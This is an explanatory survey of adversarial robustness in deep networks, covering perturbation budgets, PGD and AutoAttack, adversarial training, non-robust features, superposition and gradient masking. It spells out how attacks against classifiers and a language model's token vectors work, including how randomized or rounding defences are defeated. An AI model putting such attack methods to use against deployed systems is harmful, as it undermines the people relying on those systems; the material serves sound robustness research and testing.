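# Alternatives to dense deep-network features: do other ways of representing concepts resist adversarial attack?

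## What makes the representation of a concept robust?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input to make it fail. Ordinary deep neural networks have almost none. On CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network labels 94.78% of the images correctly. An attacker who can shift each colour value by up to about 3% of its range reduces that to 0%, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers under attack. People can still recognise what the altered photographs show.

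Most work on resisting adversarial attacks keeps the network's representation and changes the training, by showing the network attacked images. Some researchers suspect that the representation itself makes networks vulnerable. They have proposed discrete codes, sparse features, very long random codes, human-named concepts, logical rules, descriptions by parts and poses, generative models of each class, and features matched to brains. Judging these proposals requires knowing what the usual representation is, what counts as an attack, and how well the usual representation does after the best training available.

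### From an image or a sentence to a concept

An image enters a network as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first layer multiplies them by learned weights, adds learned offsets and typically sets negative results to zero. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output, and some networks have dozens of layers. A layer near the end outputs a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, most of them non-zero. This vector is the dense embedding, and the layers that produce it form the encoder.

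A single number in the embedding need not stand for anything a person would recognise. A feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents (fur, say, or a wheel), often corresponds to a direction instead: the more strongly the image shows the property, the further the embedding lies along that direction. The last layer of a classifier relies on this. For each class $k$ it holds a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$, and it computes a score from the embedding $z$:

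$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$$

For a network that chooses the highest-scoring of ten classes, the concept "frog" amounts to the region of the embedding space where the frog score is higher than the other nine.

Language models process sentences in much the same way. The model splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a learned vector for each. Every later layer updates each token's vector with information from other tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector near "river" than near "loan". To read a concept from these vectors, researchers often train a linear probe, which is another weight vector. Its dot product with the embedding indicates whether, for example, the sentence is hostile.

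A concept's representation is robust if a small change to the input cannot move the embedding across the boundary of the concept's region. The representation can fail because the encoder turns a small change into a large movement of the embedding, or because the boundary is too close to the original embedding.

### The attacker's budget

Write $f(x)$ for the class that the network assigns to an input $x$, and suppose that it is the correct class $y$. An adversarial example is an altered input $x + \delta$ with

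$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x+\delta) \ne y.$$

The change $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. Two norms dominate the literature. The max norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is ordinary distance. It limits the total change but lets the attacker concentrate all of it in a single value.

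The usual max-norm budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store brightness in 256 levels, so the attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to eight levels. The usual Euclidean budget is 0.5, or about 2.3 levels per value if spread evenly. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, so the max-norm budget allows much more total change, and scores under the two budgets are not comparable. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) gives 4/255 as the most common max-norm budget.

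All these budgets approximate "a change that a person would not mind". In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose the max norm as such an approximation and called richer notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for later research. Attacks that rotate the picture or paste a sticker over part of it fall outside the definition. Norms also suit text badly, because words are discrete and can't be changed by a small percentage. Attackers of language models swap characters or words or append a string, and their budget counts edits. Some studies instead perturb the token vectors directly, which norms can measure.

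Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. This is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, since a better attack might make it misclassify more inputs. Certified robustness is a lower bound. One common way to compute it is to track, layer by layer, the range of values that each number in the network could take over all permitted perturbations. If the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed on that input.

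One network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has both a proven and a tested figure for robustness. At 8/255, 32.24% of its answers are provably safe and 32.64% survive the strongest attack, so its true robustness is known to within half a point. But its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified images it gets right, is only 44.73%.

### Four properties that share a name

People call a representation robust when they mean any of the following:

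- It tolerates random noise, such as camera grain, which alters the input without regard to the model.
- It tolerates natural shifts in the data, such as fog, or sketches where the training set had photographs. Researchers measure this with altered versions of ImageNet; *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* used ImageNet-C, -A, -R and -Sketch.
- It tolerates damaged memory or hardware. The input is intact, but some stored bits have flipped or a component has died.
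- It tolerates a deliberate attacker, who searches for whichever permitted change does the most harm to this particular model.

A good score on images altered by noise or weather is very weak evidence that a network will withstand attack. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, also scores networks on images with common corruptions such as blur and fog. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that drops to 0% under attack keeps 73.46% accuracy on these images. Networks trained to withstand attack can also do worse than the ordinary one on corrupted images. In heavy fog, the ordinary network scored 74.4% on 1,000 images, while three networks trained to withstand attack scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an extreme case, and across all corruption types such training helps on average on CIFAR-10.

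Each proposal below is judged by how well it resists a deliberate attacker. A code that survives flipped bits may be useful on a cheap chip, but that doesn't show it can withstand someone who chooses the worst input.

### How an attack finds its perturbation

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs access to the network's weights, and it adjusts the image in the way that training adjusts the weights, only with the aim reversed:

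1. Start from the image plus a small random perturbation inside the budget.
2. Run the network and compute its loss $L$, a number that grows as the probability of the correct class falls.
3. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every input value, how the loss would change if that value rose slightly.
4. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
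5. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge. This is the projection.
6. Return to step 2 until the allotted number of steps is used up.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $\theta$ for the network's weights:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

*Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, uses the typical settings of an 8/255 budget, 2/255 steps and 100 iterations. Four steps can move a value from its starting level to the edge of the budget, so most of the iterations go toward searching for the best combination of changes. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

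Gradient ascent isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many local maxima. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at clearly different perturbations, but with nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

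Measured robustness depends a lot on the details of the attack, and the gap between two attacks can be larger than the whole improvement many papers claim. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 training method whose networks kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks, at the same budget of 8/255.

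AutoAttack is now the common standard. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and a diverse set of attacks. The suite has four parts, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run on the usual cross-entropy loss.
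- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss built from ratios of score differences. When a network is extremely confident, the slope of the cross-entropy loss shrinks almost to nothing; the ratio stays the same however large the scores are.
- FAB (fast adaptive boundary), which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square Attack, which tries random square patches of colour and watches only the network's outputs. It needs no gradient at all, so it can catch some defences that merely hide the slope (gradient masking).

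In a demonstration in the documentation by Croce and colleagues, a well-defended network labelled 46 of 50 images correctly before any attack. It still labelled 29 of them correctly under plain PGD and 27 under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Using the ratio loss then caused it to mislabel one more.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. One network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, built around a differential equation, kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 64.20% once testers added perturbations computed on a related network. RobustBench therefore lists a "best known" robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure and welcomes adaptive attacks, which testers design for a specific defence.

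The leaderboard also admits only models that generally have non-zero gradients, compute without randomness, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules affect some alternatives to dense features, because rounding an embedding to a fixed code gives zero gradients almost everywhere, and some generative classifiers run a search for every image. Results for such designs usually come from their inventors' own tests, using attacks the inventors chose.

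### Adversarial training as the baseline

Adversarial training makes the attack part of learning. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the permitted perturbation of each training image that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. For each batch, the procedure runs a few steps of PGD against the current network, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. For the next batch, it computes new perturbations against the updated network.

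If the inner maximum were computed exactly and the loss were small for an image, no permitted attack on that image could succeed. PGD only approximates the maximum, so training with it doesn't guarantee this, and a poor approximation can leave the network vulnerable. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* describes how this can happen when training uses a single-step attack. At a budget of 12/255, networks trained with plain FGSM became robust only to that attack. They reached 80.23% clean accuracy and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

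Using several steps takes more computation, because each step is another forward and backward pass through the network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) identifies this as the reason the method is hard to scale up. Larger networks and more data do improve robustness, however. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on the leaderboard. The current leader, from 2024, scores 73.71% and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images.

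These are the best entries by robust accuracy as RobustBench's tables stood in April and May 2026, with the RobustBench figures for CIFAR-100, a 100-class sibling of CIFAR-10, alongside the others:

| Test set | Norm and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | max, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | max, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
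| ImageNet | max, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

The table gives the best entries on RobustBench, and better results may have been reported elsewhere. The leaderboard has slowed down. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which measures how much clean accuracy the leaderboard's models lose compared with ordinary ones, found none newer than 2024.

Most alternatives were developed with small networks and no extra data, so comparing them all with these numbers would be unfair. A ResNet-18, a common small network, is a closer comparison. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, using a ResNet-18 and a fast, low-compute form of adversarial training. A new representation that scores 45% with a similar network therefore does not yet improve on the ordinary one.

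Even a high robustness score covers only images very close to each test image. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the four labelled differently. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual people's choices about half the time on the pictures made to separate it from another classifier. This is weak evidence of a mismatch with people, because exactly one of the two classifiers matches each choice, so a pair must average 50%. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. So adversarial training stabilises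 a network's concepts near familiar images without making them the same as ours.

### What the alternatives change

The proposals keep the goal and alter some part of the dense embedding:

- Some change the code, the values that the representation may take. Discrete codes round each vector to an entry in a fixed list, and sparse codes leave all but a few features at zero.
- Others change its geometry. Very long random codes put the vectors for different classes almost at right angles, far from one another.
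- Human-named concepts, logical rules, and parts with poses give the representation a structure, so that the answer has to follow from intermediate findings that a person could check.
- The remaining proposals change the way the representation is learned, by modelling how each class generates its images or by fitting the features to recordings from brains and to human judgements.

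## Why do small changes to an input mislead ordinary deep-network features?

An ordinary network can give nearly the same embedding to two photographs that no person would confuse. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adjusted the pixels of one image until its embedding almost matched that of an unrelated image, yet the adjusted image still looked like the original. An attacker who wants a network to classify a dog as a cat therefore doesn't have to make the image look like a cat.

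Researchers have offered several explanations, and each calls for a different fix. The network may rely on patterns that predict the label well but that people don't notice. It may pack so many features into so few dimensions that changing one interferes with reading the others. Or it may ignore most of the input, so an attacker only has to change the small part it uses. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same network.

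### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks work by altering features that are genuinely useful. In their definitions, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. Take two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label on unmodified images:

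$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

A feature can predict the label well and still be easy for an attacker to change. Suppose the strength of some fine texture averages +0.01 in pictures of dogs and −0.01 in pictures of cats, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.005. Its sign alone identifies the animal about 98% of the time. The usual budget of 8/255 is about 0.031, so an attacker can turn +0.01 into −0.02, and a person would not see the texture before or after. Ordinary training lowers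 the loss by using whatever predicts the label, and nothing in the loss distinguishes this texture from ears or a tail.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Assign each training image a wrong class by a fixed rule, for example cat for every dog and bird for every cat.
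3. Perturb the image slightly, until the classifier outputs the wrong class.
4. Store the perturbed image with the wrong class as its label.
5. Train a new classifier on these images and test it on the original test set, with the correct labels.

In this training set, a picture of a dog may be labeled "cat", so a classifier that learned only from visible content would get nearly every test image wrong. A web summary of the work, also titled *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gives the new classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 44%, where guessing would score 10%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that correlate with the target class in unmodified photographs.

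Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version with random wrong labels. In that version, the perturbation might contain slight visible evidence for the new label, which could help the classifier. The version with the fixed rule is more convincing, because the much stronger visible evidence in each image points to the wrong answer.

A companion experiment removed the non-robust features instead. For each training image, the researchers started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network gave both the same embedding. Each resulting image kept the label of the training image it imitated and contained mostly features that the robust network uses. A new network trained on these images, with no attacks during training, was much more robust on the original test set than an ordinary network. When the researchers built the images from an ordinary network's embeddings,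 the new network had good accuracy on unaltered images but almost no robustness. Vulnerability thus depends partly on which features the training data contain.

This account also explains attack transfer, in which a perturbation computed on one network often fools another that someone else trained. Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn similar non-robust features, so altering those features misleads both.

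Non-robust features do not explain every attack. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use them, and that a new network trained on these examples learns nothing that carries over to real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment and calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights.

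If non-robust features cause most of the vulnerability, changing the format of the embedding will not help much, because a discrete or sparse code can record an invisible texture as faithfully as a dense vector can. The encoder has to stop using the texture, and training on the data alone will not make it do so. That requires attacks during training, a structure that people impose, or data on what people perceive.

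### The features that adversarial training produces

Adversarial training provides one such reason, because it penalises the network for relying on anything that a small perturbation can reverse. To see what the network learns instead, Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and on a smaller version of it, with and without attacks limited in Euclidean distance. They then repeated their embedding-matching test on both the adversarially trained and the ordinary networks.

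When the researchers adjusted an image so that its embedding in an adversarially trained network matched another image's, it came to resemble the other image. When they limited how much the pixels could change, the ordinary network's embedding still came close to the target, but the adversarially trained network's did so only when the limit was far larger than the one used in training. Adversarial training therefore makes embeddings harder to manipulate well beyond the small region around each image that it protects directly.

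They also adjusted images to maximise a single component of the embedding. With ordinary networks this mostly produced patterns that meant nothing to people, but with robust networks a given component produced the same recognisable pattern whether the starting point was a photograph or noise. Matching embeddings also worked for pictures of classes that the network had never seen.

These results make robust features look more like the ones people use, but much of the evidence consists of example pictures, and Reznik and colleagues still found disagreements between robust classifiers and people. The match also results from the training, in which researchers chose perturbations that people disregard and taught the network to disregard them too. This makes the network insensitive to some of the same changes as people, but doesn't teach it what people attend to.

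### Features that share directions

The second account concerns how the network stores features, whatever patterns they stand for. Write $v_i$ for the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1, and suppose that the embedding is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more than $d$ features has to let some directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Networks commonly have to represent more features than they have dimensions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, which scores 1,000 classes using an embedding of 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3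 8B, which chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using a vector of 4,096 numbers.

To read feature $j$, the network takes the dot product of the embedding with $v_j$:

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,\big(v_j^\top v_i\big)$$

The first term is the feature itself, and the sum is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $v_j$. On natural inputs most features are inactive, so the sum stays small. A network can also subtract a small offset from each reading to suppress the remaining interference.

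An attacker can activate many features slightly, in a combination that never occurs naturally. Suppose that 400 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.05. If the attacker's total change can have Euclidean length at most $b$, the attacker can change each of the 400 features by $b/\sqrt{400} = b/20$. Each change adds $0.05 \times b/20$ to the target feature's reading, so together they add $b$, as much as changing the target feature alone by $b$.

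Stevinson and colleagues worked out the best attack for a small linear network. An encoder matrix $W_e$ compresses the input into a few dimensions, $h = W_e x$, and class $c$ gets the score $z_c = w_c \cdot h$. Their Proposition 1 gives the perturbation that most increases the score of class $k$ relative to class $j$, for a fixed Euclidean length:

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

The perturbation changes the score difference by $\delta \cdot W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$, and a dot product with a fixed vector is largest when $\delta$ points the same way as that vector. Each input feature therefore changes in proportion to how much better its direction lines up with the target class than with the original class, whether or not the feature is evidence for either class.

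### An example with five features

A simple example has five classes with one input feature each, and the correct class is the one whose feature is largest. The network has only two dimensions, so it places the five feature directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart, and scores each class along its feature's direction. When feature 0 is 1 and the others are 0, each class's score is the overlap between its direction and that of feature 0. The network correctly picks class 0, which scores 1, while the neighbouring classes 1 and 4 score $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ and classes 2 and 3, two steps away, score $\cos 144° \approx -0.81$.

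An attacker who wants the answer "class 1" computes, for each feature, its overlap with direction 1 minus its overlap with direction 0, and scales the result until the two classes tie:

| Feature | Overlap with direction 1 | Overlap with direction 0 | Difference | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 1.00 | −0.69 | −0.14 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.69 | +0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.12 | +0.22 | 0.22 |
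| 3 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −1.12 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

The largest changes fall on features 2 and 4, which belong to neither class. The perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 0.37, and a slightly longer one makes the network output "class 1". Feature 0 is still by far the largest, at 0.86, so the correct output is still "class 0".

If the network instead has five dimensions, with the five directions at right angles, features 2, 3 and 4 no longer affect the comparison. The attacker has to lower feature 0 and raise feature 1 until both equal 0.5, which takes a change of length about 0.71. At that point the correct label changes too, so the changed input is no longer an adversarial example.

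The calculation lets feature 4 fall below zero, whereas Stevinson and colleagues limited inputs in their toy task to values between 0 and 1. With that limit, the attacker has to leave feature 4 unchanged, and the flip takes about 0.47, still well below 0.71.

### Do real attacks follow the overlaps?

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on a larger version of this task, in which each class could have several input features and the correct class was the one with the largest total. They could use this rule to check whether the correct label stayed the same after each attack. They then compared the perturbations that PGD found with the direction from Proposition 1, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions.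 A version with a non-linear output gave nearly the same values.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the gradient that PGD follows is a mixture of the vectors $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$ whether or not the features overlap. Attacks without access to the gradient are a harder test, and with 90 classes their agreement was lower, at 0.79 for a method that estimates gradients from small trial changes and 0.55 for Square Attack.

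When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, which removed the overlap, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. When the researchers forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the other classes did not affect that class's inputs. In two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight, though some of that fall may come from having more classes to confuse.

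The toy networks provide a second explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the overlaps between directions are the same, and so is the best perturbation. The similarity of the directions depended on the data. When input features occurred independently, networks that started from different random weights arranged their directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

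For real images, the researchers trained vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a sequence of small patches. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores and varied its width. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class's score and compared this with the changes predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original and target classes, whose scores a successful attack is expected to change. One attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

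On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and measured pushes fell from 0.89 with two dimensions for the ten classes to 0.16 with ten dimensions. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions actually used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So overlaps shape attacks on real image classifiers, at least when the last layer is crowded.

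Overlap between class directions may not cause most of the vulnerability, because reducing it in the same networks did little for robustness. Widening the narrow layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12, but robust accuracy at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget, rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Clean accuracy rose much more, from 57.6% to 89.1%, so a smaller share of the correctly labelled images survived attack in the wide network. Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that vulnerability doesn't simply come from reduced capacity. The figures are also evidence that reducing overlap in the last layer is far from enough, though features in earlier layers may still overlap. Their paper claims only that superposition is a "sufficient (though not necessary)" condition for vulnerability.

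### Does adversarial training reduce the overlap?

If superposition were the main cause, networks that learn to resist attack should have less of it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in both directions on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features such a network packs in. They trained 30 networks, varying how rare the features were, and the networks with more features per dimension were generally easier to attack. Then they trained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, and these packed in fewer features than ordinary networks did for the same data. In the pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much average interference as the robust one.

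The number of features per dimension did not fully explain vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are more robust than others.

In real networks no one knows the true features, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, on ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet. With the same number of active dictionary features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, which the researchers take as a sign of less superposition. But activations that vary along fewer dimensions could also be easier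 to reconstruct, however crowded the features are within those dimensions. Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD attacks raised the average number of active dictionary features in the last stage from 126 to 351, which fits with attacks switching on many features at once.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this result to non-robust features. In the same kind of toy network, Elimadi strengthened 30 of the 100 input features by multiplying their values by 6, and weakened the other 70 by multiplying theirs by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of four levels of rarity, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. On this explanation, a robust network has less superposition because it stops representing features that an attacker can easily overwrite.

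However, the experiment makes that outcome very likely. The attacker could change the input by up to a tenth of the average length of the input vector, or about 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so keeping the weak features could hardly have helped. The weak features also aren't quite the ones that Ilyas and colleagues described, because those predict a label and this task has no labels. And Elimadi chose the four levels from the range where adversarial training dropped more features than ordinary training.

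Larger measurements point in both directions. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also trained sparse autoencoders, and computed each dictionary feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation. From these shares they derived an effective number of features:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

$F$ is 100 when a hundred features are equally active, and close to 1 when one feature accounts for almost all the activation. The paper measures superposition by dividing $F$ by the number of neurons in the layer.

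Adversarial training could double the number of effective features on two-class tasks, but it could cut the number by up to 60% on ten-class versions of the same small-image tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features while the deep layers gained up to four times as many. The deep layers' gain disappeared when the network was a quarter of its normal width.

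So a network can become more robust while its measured superposition rises, which rules out the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. Overlap may still be harmful, because the measure counts how many features a layer uses but captures little about the angles between them. A network could add features and still arrange them in a way that makes it less vulnerable to attack. Bereska and colleagues found reductions on harder tasks, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so these results are also easier to reconcile with those of Gorton and Lewis than they first appear. Bereska and colleagues leave the question of cause open.

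*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) trained two copies of the language model GPT-2 Small on another billion tokens, one in the ordinary way and the other with attacks on its token vectors. The attack raised the ordinary copy's loss by 1.64, but raised the loss of the copy trained with attacks by only 0.36. Both copies still did almost perfectly on a test of working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

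A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the robust copy's activations with 2.65% less error than the ordinary copy's, and 26% fewer dictionary features were active on the test sentences. The error reduction is small compared with the gain in robustness. Elimadi then looked for the smallest set of connections that reproduced the behaviour. The robust copy needed 1,000 connections to recover 70% of it, compared with 512 for the ordinary copy, but only 2,000 to recover 95%, compared with 16,000. Features that are easier to separate therefore don't always go with a simpler computation. The experiment also doesn't settle whether overlap causes vulnerability, because it varied the training and observed the features, without varying the features directly.

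If superposition is a large part of the problem, a representation should resist attack better when it has more dimensions or fewer features active at once, as long as the encoder uses the extra room. This is the reason for trying very long codes and sparse ones.

This account is hard to separate from the first because both predict attack transfer and can explain the relabelled images. Ilyas and colleagues take the 44% as proof that the photographs contain fragile patterns. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right, so a new network can still learn from them. The accounts differ on whether a feature is fragile in itself or only because other features interfere with it. In the superposition account, the same feature could become robust if the network stored it at right angles to the directions that decide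 the class.

### Classifiers that discard most of the input

A third explanation, often called feature compression, is that a classifier uses little of the information in its input. Its decision may depend on only a few dozen combinations of a CIFAR-10 photograph's 3,072 values, so changes in all other directions would not affect it. The set of images that the network confidently assigns to one class, called a perceptual manifold, can then extend far in those directions.

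A rough calculation gives the cost. Suppose that typical images of two classes lie a distance $D$ apart in $d$ dimensions. A classifier that uses the whole difference can put its boundary halfway, and the attacker has to move an image by $D/2$. Suppose instead that the network first keeps only $m$ directions, chosen without regard to the classes. On average these preserve a fraction $m/d$ of the squared distance, so the two classes end up $D\sqrt{m/d}$ apart. An attacker who spends the whole budget on the directions that the network keeps needs only

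$$\frac{D}{2}\sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}$$

With $d = 3072$ and $m = 30$, that is about a tenth of the original distance. Random noise falls mostly in directions that don't affect the embedding, so noise as large as the attack would typically move the embedding only a tenth as far. This is one reason a network can handle random noise well and still fail under attack.

The calculation is exaggerated because a trained network's directions aren't random. In this simple case, a single direction would be enough if it ran straight from one class to the other, so which dimensions a network keeps matters more than how many.

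Stevinson and colleagues make a similar point with two three-class networks whose best attacks differ even though both networks use two dimensions. In both, classes 1 and 2 lie at right angles. The third class lies midway between them in the first network, and at 45 degrees to class 1, on the side away from class 2, in the second. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the third class's input unchanged in the first network but changes it strongly in the second. Their vision transformer results also count against a simple version of this account, because going from two dimensions to ten in the last layer hardly improved robustness.

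If feature compression explains the vulnerability, representations that have to account for more of the input, such as a model of how each class generates its images, should resist attack better. This seems to conflict with the first explanation, which implies that a robust network should use less of the information in the data and give up the predictive textures. Results from Engstrom and colleagues suggest how a network could retain more of the input while relying less on those textures. They could recover an image that looked like the original from a robust network's embedding, so the embedding kept much of the visible content, even though adversarial training had discouraged the network from using fine patterns that an attacker can reverse.

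## How can a claim that a representation is robust be tested?

Researchers who propose a new representation usually test it by attacking it. If the attack fails, the representation may be robust, or the attack may be bad. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows how easily people mistake a bad attack for a robust defence, with an example from a leading computer-security conference. The defended classifier had 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Carlini ran the inventors' own attack, which was meant to raise the loss, accuracy on a sample of images went up to 100%. He then changed one character of the code so that the attack lowered the loss instead, and accuracy fell to 5%.

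### How a design can hide the gradient

If the gradient is zero, wrong or random, PGD can fail to find a harmful change that exists within the budget, a problem called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner traced it to rounding and similar operations, randomness, and long iterative computations in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Many alternatives to dense features use at least one of these.

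Suppose that a system rounds every brightness value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. It rounds 0.33, 0.34 and 0.345 all to 0.3, so the slope at 0.34 is zero and PGD leaves the value where it is. But if an attacker raises the value by 0.02 to 0.36, which is within the usual budget of about 0.031, the system rounds it to 0.4, and the network's input changes by 0.1. Rounding therefore hides the gradient but leaves the system vulnerable, and near a threshold it makes the attacker's change larger.

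A system that adds noise or resizes the image at random has a different gradient each time it runs, and an attack computed for one random draw may not work on the next. The remedy is to average over many draws. If $t$ is a random transformation, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

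One defence randomly resized and padded each ImageNet photograph. The strongest attack its inventors tried reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they considered it computationally impossible to attack over many more random choices of size and padding. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices and reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

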